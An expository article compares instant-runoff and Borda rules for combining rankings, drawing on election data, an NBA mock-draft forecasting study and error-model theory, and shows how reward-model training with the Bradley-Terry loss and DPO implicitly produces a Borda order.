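| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

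Before the change, A and B have six first places each and C has five. C is eliminated, its five rankings pass to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. The change moves two raters' first places from B to A, and this makes A lose. A now has eight first places, C has five and B has four, so B is eliminated. Its four rankings pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

Delemazure and Peters explain that moving A above B both helps A and weakens B. Here, weakening B eliminates the rival A could beat and leaves A facing C, to which it loses. If the two raters had instead tied A and B for first place, with a full vote for each, A would have had eight votes, B six and C five, so C would still have been eliminated and A would still have won. Delemazure and Peters prove that, when tied candidates each receive a full vote, moving the winner up into a tie in this way never makes it lose.

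The Alaska election had the same weakness. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that if 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated before Begich. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451, so the extra first-place votes would have made Peltola lose.

Monotonicity failures are uncommon in large elections, as the 1.6% rate in the American data suggests, but they are more common in close ones. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 33% of extremely close elections had a monotonicity failure. With only five or ten raters, changing one or two votes will often change which response is eliminated, so the low rate in public elections may not hold for preference data. In training, a monotonicity failure would produce a label that ranks a response lower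 because more raters ranked it first.

### How often a weak option wins

Instant-runoff rules out some bad winners. Barring ties, an option that loses every direct comparison cannot win, because it would lose the final round between two options. With three options, the one with the fewest first-place rankings cannot win either. But the winner may still have the lowest Borda total, as B does in the thirteen-rater example.

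McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, estimated how often instant-runoff voting elects the least popular of three candidates. If every complete ranking is equally likely and the electorate is very large, the winner has the lowest Borda total in 2.8% of elections. They also simulated voters and candidates on one or two political dimensions, with voters preferring closer candidates. In these simulations, the candidate with the lowest utility is the one with the greatest total distance from the voters. In the runs with partial ballots, each voter had a 35% chance of naming only one candidate, and unlisted candidates shared the leftover Borda points.

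| Simulated electorate | Lowest Borda total wins: complete ballots | Lowest Borda total wins: partial ballots | Lowest utility wins: complete ballots | Lowest utility wins: partial ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, voters clustered in the centre | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| One dimension, voters polarised | 8.9% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Two dimensions, voters polarised on both | 12.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 21.2% |

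Polarisation raises the risk because a central candidate, like C in the thirteen-rater example, can be many people's second choice but few people's first. When that candidate is eliminated, the two who remain each have strong support on one side and little on the other. Partial ballots make the winner less likely to have the lowest Borda total, for reasons McCune and Wilson cannot fully explain, but much more likely to have the lowest utility.

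In real elections, instant-runoff counting rarely picks the candidate with the lowest Borda total. McCune and Wilson ran each election until three candidates remained, then compared their Borda totals. Using the actual ballots, with leftover points shared among the unranked candidates, the candidate with the lowest total won none of 401 American elections, none of 325 Australian ones and four of 1,128 Scottish ones. When they filled in the missing places in proportion to the complete ballots, the counts rose to one, one and 17. The candidate with the most last places won more often, in 2.7% of the American elections, 5.9% of the Australian and 9.0% of the Scottish. Most of the Scottish contests were designed to elect several people, which probably inflates their figures.

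Most prompts probably resemble these elections more than the polarised simulations, but prompts where raters want incompatible answers may not. For those prompts, the 21.2% figure is as much a reason for caution about partial rankings as about instant-runoff, because the candidate with the lowest utility won about as often when McCune and Wilson chose winners by pairwise majority on the same kind of partial ballots.

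## The basketball-draft study in which instant-runoff beat Borda

Unlike the winner of an election, a forecast can be checked against a correct answer once the event has happened. Each year the 30 teams of the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players, normally 60 over two rounds. In the months beforehand, journalists and enthusiasts publish mock drafts, which predict the order in which the teams will choose the players. Fisher and Montague combined mock drafts by repeated runoff and by a Borda count, then compared the results with the real drafts of 2009 to 2021. Repeated runoff was more accurate on average. One needs to know how large the advantage was and what produced it before applying the result to rankings of AI responses.

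The draft suits such a test fairly well because the forecasters are all trying to predict the same thing. Treating the draft order as a single correct ranking is still a simplification, since each team chooses for itself. In 2017, Boston traded the first pick to Philadelphia for the third pick and other assets, then chose Jayson Tatum third. Fisher and Montague think Tatum would probably have gone first without the trade. Trades like this cause some forecasting errors that no method of combining lists can fix.

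### The lists and the two counts

The database contains 1,265 mock drafts, most of which stop by the 30th pick, the end of the first round. Of these, 77 stop within the first 14 picks and 714 stop between the 15th and the 30th. Another 312 lists have 31 to 60 names, and 162 have more than 60. The second round is much harder to predict, partly because the players are closer in ability and partly because one early surprise changes the picks after it. These lists are top-truncated rankings. An author who stops at 30 knows that other players exist and expects them to be drafted later or not at all.

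Coverage also varies by year. The database has nearly every mock draft on the internet for 2018 and 2019, 744 in all. Lists for earlier seasons come from online archives, and there are only five for 2009.

The study's Borda count gives a player 60 points for each first place, 59 for each second place and so on, regardless of the list's length. A player gets no points from a list that leaves them out. The other method, which Fisher and Montague call ranked-choice aggregation, is repeated runoff.

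### Rank-biased distance

Ordinary rank correlations need both lists to contain the same names, which a mock draft and a real draft rarely do. Averaging the errors in position doesn't work for undrafted players unless they are assigned a position, so one analyst put them all 61st. Fisher and Montague instead use rank-biased distance, which is based on a measure of overlap that Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed for lists such as search results in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010).

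To calculate it, take the first d names on each list, count how many appear on both, and divide by d. Repeat this at every depth, then take a weighted average in which each depth counts for slightly less than the one before. If X(d) is the number of shared names in the first d places, then

overlap = ((1 − q)/q) × the sum over d of q^d × X(d)/d,

and rank-biased distance is one minus the overlap. Identical lists are at distance zero, and lists with no names in common are at distance one. Where a list stops early, the calculation uses the rate of agreement up to that point as an estimate for the missing part.

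The value of q, between zero and one, controls how quickly the weights fall. Fisher and Montague chose 0.98. Early picks dominate even with q this close to one, because a name in first place counts at every depth, while a name in 31st place counts only from depth 31 onwards. The first 14 picks carry 51% of the weight and all 60 carry 89%. The same formula gives the first round about 72% and the second only 17%. Swapping the first two players in an otherwise perfect forecast lowers the score by 0.02, about 54 times as much as swapping the 30th and 31st.

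The thirteen-rater example suggests that such a measure does not automatically favour instant-runoff. Suppose the correct order there is C, B, A. The Borda order (C, A, B) and the repeated-runoff order (B, C, A) each have one neighbouring pair reversed, so a measure that counts reversed pairs rates them equally. Rank-biased distance gives Borda an error of about 0.01 and repeated runoff 0.02, because runoff's mistake involves first place. Top-weighting magnifies differences between the rules at the top of the ranking, whichever rule they favour, and shrinks differences further down. That makes sense for a team with an early pick, but less so for a reward model that learns from every pair of responses, where the order of third and fourth place usually counts as much as the order of first and second.

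### Thirteen drafts

For each season, Fisher and Montague ranked the two combined forecasts by error alongside every author's last mock draft from the 30 days before the draft. In the table below, the 100th percentile is the most accurate forecast and zero is the least. The last column gives the gap between the two methods as a number of places in that ranking, and is negative where Borda was ahead.

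| Draft | Individual forecasts | Repeated runoff, percentile | Borda, percentile | Runoff's lead in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5 | 100 | 83 | 1 |
| 2010 | 11 | 67 | 42 | 3 |
| 2011 | 9 | 90 | 80 | 1 |
| 2012 | 8 | 78 | 56 | 2 |
| 2013 | 15 | 44 | 50 | −1 |
| 2014 | 8 | 89 | 67 | 2 |
| 2015 | 15 | 38 | 44 | −1 |
| 2016 | 8 | 67 | 78 | −1 |
| 2017 | 37 | 92 | 89 | 1 |
| 2018 | 67 | 100 | 91 | 6 |
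| 2019 | 70 | 62 | 55 | 5 |
| 2020 | 22 | 52 | 61 | −2 |
| 2021 | 37 | 95 | 87 | 3 |

Fisher and Montague report that repeated runoff averaged the 74th percentile, though their table gives the 75th, and that Borda averaged the 68th. The two methods rank third and sixth among the 26 forecasters with at least three seasons of data, counting the methods themselves. The two people ahead of runoff, Kyle Irving and Kevin O'Connor, have only three and four seasons, but they also beat it over those same seasons, by 83 to 70 and 78 to 63. The study's claim that either method is more accurate over time than any single forecaster is therefore too strong, though both methods did better than most forecasters and had a forecast for every season.

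Runoff did better than Borda in nine of the thirteen seasons and worse in four. Fisher and Montague describe runoff as similar or better in every season except 2013 and 2016, which fits these results only if Borda's other two wins, in 2015 and 2020, count as near-ties. The two methods ranked next to each other in six seasons.

Runoff and Borda also alternated as the more accurate method within seasons. Fisher and Montague found this when they recombined the lists as each draft approached, using only each author's latest list from the previous ten days. Runoff was ahead at the end of both 2018 and 2019, when accuracy matters most. A poster from the same project, Yu, Fisher and Montague (2021), in *Expert Elicitation*, had reported that runoff performed better "at any given day", which the later analysis does not support. A June 2026 news story from BYU, Fisher's university, also overstates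 the result in reporting that runoff "consistently beat" Borda.

Fisher and Montague report no test of significance, but the table allows a rough one. If the methods were equally good, runoff would still win nine or more of thirteen seasons about 13% of the time. The sizes of the gaps are slightly stronger evidence for runoff. Its average lead is 7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 14.

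That average depends heavily on seasons with few forecasts, where a difference of one place changes the percentile by many points. Runoff led Borda by an average of 14 points in the six seasons with 11 or fewer individual forecasts, but by about one point in the seven with 15 or more. But when measured in places, runoff's two biggest leads came in 2018 and 2019, which have by far the best data, and in 2018 it was the most accurate of 69 forecasts.

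Percentiles also don't measure how much more accurate one forecast is than another. Errors just before a draft are generally between 0.1 and 0.2, so with around 70 forecasts in a season, a gap of five or six places could reflect a very small difference in error. Repeated runoff was probably a little better at this task than this version of Borda, but there is little evidence for a stronger conclusion.

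### How Robert Horry came fifth

Fisher and Montague think Borda's weakness is that one unusual list can have too much influence. They illustrate this with the five lists of great basketball players from the previous section. The first four are loosely based on popular websites, and the fifth ranks players by championships won.

| Place | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | List 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
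| 1 | Jordan | Jordan | Jordan | Jordan | Horry |
| 2 | James | James | James | James | Abdul-Jabbar |
| 3 | Abdul-Jabbar | Abdul-Jabbar | Russell | Russell | Jordan |
| 4 | Russell | Russell | Abdul-Jabbar | Bryant | Pippen |
| 5 | Bryant | Johnson | Johnson | Abdul-Jabbar | Bryant |

With five points for first place and one for fifth, Jordan gets 23 points, James 16, Abdul-Jabbar 13 and Russell 10. Robert Horry comes fifth with five points, all from one list. Kobe Bryant appears on three lists but gets only four points.

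Under repeated runoff, Jordan takes first place and James second, each with four of the five lists. For third place, Abdul-Jabbar and Russell have two votes each and Horry has one. Horry drops out, the fifth list's vote passes to Abdul-Jabbar, and he beats Russell 3 to 2. Russell then takes fourth place. For fifth, Bryant and Johnson have two votes each and Horry again has one. Horry and then Pippen drop out, which gives Bryant the fifth list's vote and fifth place. Johnson comes sixth and Horry seventh.

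Under repeated runoff, the eccentric list decided third and fifth place because the other four lists were evenly split over each. But its own favourite still finished below players who were each backed by two lists.

Small changes to the Borda count also move Horry out of the top five. The first four places are the same under every method below.

| Count | Fifth | Sixth | Seventh | Eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
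| Borda, nothing for unlisted players | Horry | Bryant | Johnson and Pippen (tied) | – |
| Borda, leftover points shared | Bryant | Horry | Johnson | Pippen |
| Borda, recounted after each place | Bryant | Johnson | Horry | Pippen |
| Repeated runoff | Bryant | Johnson | Horry | Pippen |

In the second row, the three players missing from each list share its leftover points equally, and Bryant beats Horry by 12 to 11. The third row keeps the original five-point scale and gives unlisted players nothing, but deletes each winner and recounts, as repeated runoff does. After the first four winners are deleted, Bryant has 13 points, Johnson 10, Horry 5 and Pippen 4. Recounting alone therefore reproduces the runoff order in this example, without any eliminations.

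The comparison in the draft study has the same ambiguity, because it compares a repeated rule with a one-off count. Boehmer and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in simulations. Repeatedly picking and deleting the Borda winner gave much the same order as a single Borda count, and both orders were about equally close to the Kemeny ranking. Repetition made far more difference to orders based on first places. However, the simulated rankings were complete, whereas mock drafts are short lists. Deleting the leading names from short lists can move a player from near the bottom of several lists to the top, so recounting may help Borda more with mock drafts than it did in the simulations.

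A study of disease outbreaks gives better evidence that a few unusual raters can sway Borda. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) treated 37 models of the 2014 Ebola epidemic as voters, each with a complete ranking of six options. Reducing transmission at funerals won under both Borda and instant-runoff. It won instant-runoff in the first round, because 22 of the models ranked it first. The Borda result was much closer, at 197 points to 191 for reducing transmission in the community.

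Probert and colleagues then added models that always put one chosen option first and ranked the others at random. The Borda winner changed sooner than the winner under any other rule they tried. Each added model that favours the community option gives it six points and gives the funeral option three on average, so two or three such models can erase the lead. Under instant-runoff, the 22 first places remain a majority until a seventh model joins. The experiment had no correct answer to check against, so it measures how easily each result changes, not how accurate it is. Several raters who share an odd opinion can also be a much bigger problem for instant-runoff than one such rater.

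### Where a short list ends

All the lists of great players have five names, so that example cannot show what happens when lengths differ. In the draft data, the last player on a 30-name list gets 31 points, and the player who would have come next gets none. That drop is larger than the 29-point gap between the first and last players on the list. On a 14-name list, the drop is from 47 points to zero.

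Suppose six authors list 30 players and four list 60. Player X is 30th on two of the short lists, missing from the other four, and 45th on all the long ones. Player Y narrowly misses every short list and is 31st on every long one. X gets 62 points from the short lists and 64 from the long ones, 126 in total, while Y gets 120. X finishes ahead even though four of the six authors who rank one above the other prefer Y. If unlisted players instead share the leftover points on the 60-place scale, each gets 15.5 from a short list, and Y wins by 213 to 188.

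The longer scale also weakens the Horry effect. A first place is worth 60 points, the same as two 31st places combined. Among dozens of lists, a single first-place ranking could probably lift an otherwise unlisted player no higher than the late second round, where errors hardly count. The example of the great players therefore does little to explain why Borda did worse on real mock drafts.

It is hard to say how much the drop at the end of short lists hurt Borda. Most lists presumably name the leading prospects, so the treatment of unlisted players should matter little in the first few picks, which carry much of the weight in the error measure. But picks 15 to 60 carry about 38% of the weight, and even a small improvement could have reversed Borda's one-place defeat. Fisher and Montague tried no other way of scoring unlisted players. They prefer giving these players zero points over averaging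 positions, because an average requires every player to appear on every list, but they don't consider sharing the leftover points among the unlisted players. Other researchers cannot easily run that comparison because the full dataset is proprietary, though Fisher and Montague say the individual mock drafts are widely available online.

It is also unclear how the study counted a runoff majority, because the published algorithm and the worked example differ on whether exhausted lists still count towards it. In the draft data, about five lists in eight have 30 names or fewer, and a majority of all authors becomes impossible once half the lists have run out. If the final forecasts were as short as the rest of the database, half would have run out early in the second round. The study's second-round forecasts therefore probably required only a majority of the lists that still had names left, which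 would have given the authors with the longest lists most of the influence.

### Complete rankings by military analysts

Etesamipour and Hammell (2020) compared the two rules on complete rankings in *Investigation of Ranking Methods Within the Military Value of Information*. In the summer of 2019, 34 military participants ranked the cards in each of ten decks by value. Five decks had five cards and five had seven. Each card represented a piece of intelligence and listed its source's reliability, its content's credibility and its age. Etesamipour and Hammell combined the rankings by Borda counting, by repeated runoff and by the Schulze method, which works from pairwise majorities.

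The study measured error by the number of pairs of cards in the wrong order, with every pair counting equally. Borda and repeated runoff differed in accuracy on only two decks. Runoff made one fewer error on one and one more on the other, so the two rules made the same number of errors over all 155 pairs. All three methods put the correct card first in every deck.

"Correct" here means the order produced by a prototype computer system that Etesamipour and Hammell also hoped to validate. Its rules came from interviews with intelligence experts. On two of the seven-card decks, the combined rankings ordered six or seven of the 21 pairs differently from the prototype, and the researchers then checked its rules as well as their data.

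The experiment had no short lists and no top-weighted measure, and instant-runoff showed no advantage over Borda. This is weak evidence that missing entries explain much of Borda's deficit in the draft study. Ten small decks could not reveal a modest difference, and the two rules would usually give similar results if most participants ranked the cards similarly. Etesamipour and Hammell recommended Borda because it was much easier to implement.

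## Which kinds of independent error favour each rule

The basketball drafts and the intelligence cards show how the two rules performed, but not which kinds of error each rule handles best. We can work that out theoretically in the simple case where the options have one true order and raters make independent errors of the same kind. The two standard models of such errors are Mallows and Plackett-Luce.

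In the Mallows model, a rater compares every pair of options and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, above one half. If the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the rater starts again. The probability of a ranking is then proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it reverses from the true order and φ is (1 − p)/p. Every rater reports the true order when φ is zero, and all rankings become equally likely as φ approaches one.

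In the Plackett-Luce model, every option has a strength, and a rater fills the places from the top. An option's chance of coming first is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. The rater fills each later place in the same way from the options that remain. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model, where an option's strength is exp(r).

### The errors that suit each rule

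A rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator if it always returns the outcome that makes the observed rankings most probable. Under the Mallows model, each extra pairwise disagreement with a rater multiplies the probability by φ, so the Kemeny ranking is the order that makes the observed rankings most probable. In the thirteen-rater example, the Kemeny ranking is C, B, A, which matches 23 pairwise judgments, compared with 22 for the Borda order and 18 for the repeated-runoff order. If φ is one half, the observed rankings are twice as probable under the Kemeny order as under the Borda order, and 32 times as probable as under the repeated-runoff order.

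Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether each of several common voting rules is a maximum-likelihood estimator under some error model. They required raters' errors to be independent and follow the same distribution, because every rule has such a model if the errors can depend on one another.

For every rule that adds up points for positions, including Borda, there is a kind of independent error under which the rule picks the most probable correct winner, and one under which it picks the most probable correct order. To prove this for winners, suppose the chance of a ranking is proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points it gives to the correct winner. Multiplying these chances over all raters gives a value proportional to 2 to the power of that option's total, so the option with the highest total is the most probable winner.

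Under some model of independent error, instant-runoff's elimination order is always the most likely full order, but no such model makes its winner always the most likely best option. The table shows the chance of each ranking when the true order is A, B, C. The Mallows column sets φ at one half, and the Plackett-Luce column gives A, B and C strengths of 4, 2 and 1. The last two columns use Conitzer and Sandholm's models for full orders, with illustrative constants for elimination order.

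| Ranking | Mallows | Plackett-Luce | Model that suits Borda | Model that suits elimination order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 38% | 38% | 38% | 41% |
| A, C, B | 19% | 19% | 19% | 41% |
| B, A, C | 19% | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| B, C, A | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| C, A, B | 10% | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |
| C, B, A | 5% | 5% | 4% | 0.1% |

The model that suits Borda is much like the two standard ones, but the model that suits elimination order describes odd raters. They almost never put the worst option first, yet they order the options below the best one at random. If the thirteen raters were like that, their rankings would be most probable when the true order is B, A, C, the elimination order. The rankings are therefore evidence that C is the best response under the Mallows model and the worst under this one.

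Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia (2009) found in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single model of rater error makes elimination order the most probable order for panels of every size, because the serious errors have to become rarer as the panel grows. A suitable model exists only if the number of raters is capped.

Conitzer and Sandholm's argument about winners uses two panels. If A is the most probable winner given each panel's rankings, A must also be the most probable winner given all the rankings together, because the probabilities of independent rankings multiply. Instant-runoff can violate this requirement, as in this example adapted from theirs.

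| Ranking | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Both panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Under instant-runoff, C drops out on panel 1 and A beats B by 7 to 6. On panel 2, B drops out and A beats C by 7 to 6. When the panels are combined, A has the fewest first places, so it drops out first and B wins. A wins the Borda count in all three cases.

The example also rules out repeated runoff as a maximum-likelihood order. Repeated runoff gives A, B, C on each panel but B, A, C on the two combined. The result for elimination order therefore doesn't extend to repeated runoff, the version of instant-runoff that did well in the draft study. A developer who collected rankings in two batches could get the same order from each batch and a different one after pooling them.

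### How many rankings each rule needs

A rule can be accurate without being a maximum-likelihood estimator. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) consider maximum likelihood too strict a test and instead measure how many rankings a rule needs to recover the whole true order. Under the Mallows model, the Kemeny rule needs the fewest. For any rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent order, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options, and no rule can improve on that rate of growth.

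Suppose raters order neighbouring options correctly three times in four, so φ is one third. With 20 options, 58 complete rankings are enough for the pairwise majorities to give the true order with 95% probability. Ordering the options by first places alone would take at least 48 million rankings to succeed even 75% of the time. Almost nobody puts either of the two worst options first, so there is almost no evidence about which is worse.

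Elimination order has the same problem, but repeated runoff avoids it. After the best options are removed, the rankings of the rest still follow the Mallows model, and the best remaining option comes first on more than two thirds of them, so it usually has an outright majority. With 101 rankings, repeated runoff gets all 20 places right with 95% probability.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of rankings Borda needs grows at most slightly faster than the square of the number of options. This upper bound is probably too high for the Mallows model, where options seldom land far from their true places. The theory therefore gives a strong reason to prefer Borda to elimination order for a full ranking, but not to repeated runoff.

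Varying the length of the rankings makes them awkward to count, but it can also add information that equally short rankings lack. Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, studied raters who pick their favourite options without ordering them. The number of raters needed to recover the true ranking grows exponentially with the number of options if everyone picks the same fixed number, but only polynomially if each rater picks a random number of options. This is because a fixed number mostly reveals which options fall on either side of one cut-off, while random numbers move the cut-off up and down the order.

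### Reliable and unreliable lower places

With three options and a small panel, the differences are smaller. The next table gives the approximate chance that 25 raters get a pair in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error. The first two rows use the Mallows model with φ = 0.5. In the last row, raters choose only their first place carefully. A comes first in 50% of rankings, B in 30% and C in 20%, and the other two places are random.

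| Errors and pair | First places only | Borda | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, A against B | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Mallows, B against C | 13% | 5% | 4% |
| Random lower places, A against B | 13% | 15% | 15% |

When the lower places are reliable, ignoring them more than doubles the error on B and C. Elimination order ignores them here because it puts the option with the fewest first places last. Repeated runoff removes A and then compares B and C by pairwise majority, so it does slightly better than Borda. Under the Mallows model, the direction of each comparison is informative, while the distance between two options on a ranking adds some noise to the Borda count.

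When the lower places are random, counting only first places is the most accurate method. Instant-runoff gets little of this benefit because it eliminates C and transfers C's votes to random second choices. If the raters had stopped after their first choice, both rules would have counted only first places, and the error would have fallen to 13%. Asking for a complete ranking can therefore make the result less accurate if raters don't care about the lower places.

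Random lower places hurt Borda more when rankings are longer. Suppose there are ten options, A and B keep their shares of first places, and the other eight divide the remaining 20%. Borda's error rises to about 17%, while the pairwise majority's stays at 15%. This could plausibly give instant-runoff an advantage on mock drafts, whose later places are hard to predict. There is less reason to expect an advantage when annotators rank four responses.

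The lower places on real ballots usually contain some information. In *Who is in Your Top Three?*, Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019) studied votes in which residents of American cities chose local projects to fund. In one setting, asking 400 voters for a single favourite would identify the best option 80% of the time, and asking for two would raise this to 99.9%. They also found that, under the Mallows model, asking voters for their favourite half of the options can be best even when the aim is to find one winner.

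The evidence on top-weighted scales is more mixed. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (2016) tested scales by how many comparisons with a known answer they got right. Borda did better than the reciprocal scale on simulated data, with 94.8% correct against 92.7% in one set of Plackett-Luce tests. The reciprocal scale did slightly better on two real datasets, with 95.4% against 94.7% and 92.0% against 91.9%. Real raters may be a little less reliable in the lower places than the standard models imply, but gaps this small could easily have other causes.

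Adding raters will make the rules agree only if better options tend to do better at every cutoff in the ranking. Garg and colleagues show that, as raters are added, all point scales eventually give the same order if, for every k, a better option is more likely than a worse one to be in a rater's top k. With enough raters, instant-runoff also reaches the true order under both the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models. But the thirteen-rater example doesn't meet the condition, because A has more first places than C while C is in more raters' top two. Borda and instant-runoff would still disagree on a larger panel that split in the same proportions, whatever its size.

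If raters also want different things, there is no true order to recover, but we can still measure how much total utility a rule loses. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) measures this loss for voters whose errors follow the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model. In the worst case, the total utility of Borda's winner is lower than the best option's by a factor that does not depend on the number of options. When the winner is chosen by first places or by several related rules, the factor grows with the number of options or rises exponentially as voters make fewer errors. This is another argument against relying on first places alone, but it does not directly compare Borda with instant-runoff.

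### Choosing winners or removing losers

Boehmer and colleagues came closest to testing these ideas. They compared three ways to build a full ranking from points: sorting the options by total, repeatedly removing the top scorer and giving it the next place, and repeatedly removing the lowest scorer and giving it the last free place. If only first places earn points, removing the lowest scorer gives the instant-runoff elimination order, and removing the top scorer works like a repeated runoff without transfers.

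They simulated 10,000 elections at each of eleven noise levels in the Mallows model, with 100 voters and ten options. They measured accuracy by the share of the 45 pairs of options that a method ordered differently from the Kemeny ranking. When voters' rankings reversed a quarter of the pairs on average, choosing winners by first places differed from the Kemeny ranking on 0.4% of pairs, or about one pair in every five or six elections. This method was closer to the Kemeny ranking than the other two first-place methods at every noise level.

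In another test, Boehmer and colleagues placed voters and options at random on a line, and each voter preferred closer options. Repeatedly choosing the winner by first places gave a ranking that differed from the Kemeny ranking on 27% of pairs, while elimination order and sorting by first places both differed on 43%. A random order would differ on about 50%.

According to the abstract, choosing winners is the best way to detect the "true" ranking. This holds for counts of first places but not for Borda, where repetition made little difference. All three Borda methods matched the Kemeny ranking on every pair when voters agreed completely, and differed from it on about 10% of pairs when every ranking was equally likely. The Kemeny ranking is only an estimate of the true order, though it is the best estimate under the Mallows model. The test with voters on a line had no true order.

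In simulations by Boehmer and colleagues, a scale that gives one point to every option in a voter's top half came closer to the Kemeny ranking than scales based only on first places or only on last places. They did not test repeated runoff itself, so the simulations are not evidence that it beats Borda.

Shortening the rankings doesn't clearly favour either rule. In Ayadi and colleagues' simulations of top-truncated rankings with high noise, instant-runoff and Borda with shared leftover points both did worse than the reciprocal scale but better than the other rules. When they drew 2,000 rankings of 20 options at a fairly high noise level, all the rules except the reciprocal scale performed very similarly. The choice between Borda and instant-runoff may therefore matter little for finding a winner when panels are large and errors are independent.

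### Choosing a rule without knowing the errors

Developers rarely know which error model fits their raters. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose using the rankings themselves to choose a rule. Their method repeatedly splits the raters at random into two groups, runs each candidate rule on both groups, and picks the rule whose two resulting orders differ least on average. In simulations with a known error model, the method picked the maximum-likelihood rule when that rule was among the candidates.

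The method doesn't assume that correct answers exist, which suits preference data. A developer could use it to compare Borda and repeated runoff on prompts that each have many raters. But agreement between the groups doesn't prove accuracy, because a mistake common to most raters would appear in both.

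## What reward-model training already does, and where another count could enter

A reward model gives each response a single score, so training one combines raters' preferences even if developers never count votes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard training combines them by Borda count under certain conditions. Adding an explicit Borda count may therefore change little, whereas instant-runoff needs a separate step.

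### The Bradley-Terry loss and the Borda theorem

A loss measures how badly a reward model's scores fit the recorded preferences. If a rater preferred y to z, the Bradley-Terry loss for that comparison is

log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

This loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if y's score is one point higher, and 1.31 if it is one point lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

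The proof starts from the best-fitting scores. At that point, moving one response's score up or down no longer reduces the loss, which means that the response's predicted wins must equal its recorded wins. If n raters have each ranked every response,

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of N(y, z)/n,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the chance of winning with a lead of t, and N(y, z) is the number of raters who place y above z. The right-hand side is y's Borda total divided by n. Now add one half to both sides, as if y had also met itself and tied. The left-hand side is then the expected number of wins against the whole list for a response with y's score, and this number always rises with the score. A response with a higher Borda total must therefore have a higher score.

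If one response wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. Adding a small penalty on large scores keeps the score finite without changing the order of the responses. Halpern and colleagues trace the Bradley-Terry equation back to earlier work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

In the thirteen-rater example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for C, −0.10 for A and −0.21 for B, which is Borda's order.

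| Preference | Share of raters | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 54% | 60% |
| C over B | 69% | 63% |
| A over B | 46% | 53% |

Like the Borda count, the reward model puts A above B although most raters prefer B, but the gap is only 0.10 points.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data, ranking responses by the factor by which DPO changes their probability also gives the Borda order.

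Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons that mixed two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response to a prompt designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The model trained on both aims scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. This fits the theorem, but many other ways of averaging the two aims would also give a figure between 4% and 52%.

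### When the conditions fail

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that all pairs are equally likely to appear, that data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any response any score. The assumption of unlimited data matters least, because if the thirteen raters' rankings supply all their pairs, the equation above holds exactly for those thirteen people. More data help only when the recorded pairs are a sample of what raters would have said.

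Whether pairs appear equally often depends on how the developer collects them. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), developers commonly generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or all of them. Labelling all pairs makes each appear equally often. Labelling one pair leaves nothing to count within a prompt, so any Borda-like averaging has to happen across prompts that the model represents similarly.

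Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when some responses appear more often than others, provided the two members of each pair are drawn independently. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a randomly drawn response, so how often each response appears can change the order. If A and B each appear more than twice as often as C, they are compared mostly with each other, and B overtakes A because it wins that comparison by 7 to 6.

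Truncated rankings also mean that some pairs are compared more often than others. If the six raters who prefer A name only A, they don't compare B with C, so that pair appears seven times while the other two pairs appear thirteen times each. The best-fitting order becomes B, C, A. Repeated runoff and Borda counting with shared leftover points give the same order. So standard training and repeated runoff can agree on partial rankings even when they disagree on the complete ones.

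Comparing some pairs more often than others distorts the result more when the model is too simple to fit the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a deliberately limited policy. DPO made the best response the least likely, at 21%, when the numbers of comparisons were uneven, but the most likely, at 48%, when every pair was compared ten times.

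Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they must also score responses that no rater has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest restricted case, where each response has a fixed list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. Training can also miss an order that agrees with every pairwise majority, even when some weighted sum would produce that order.

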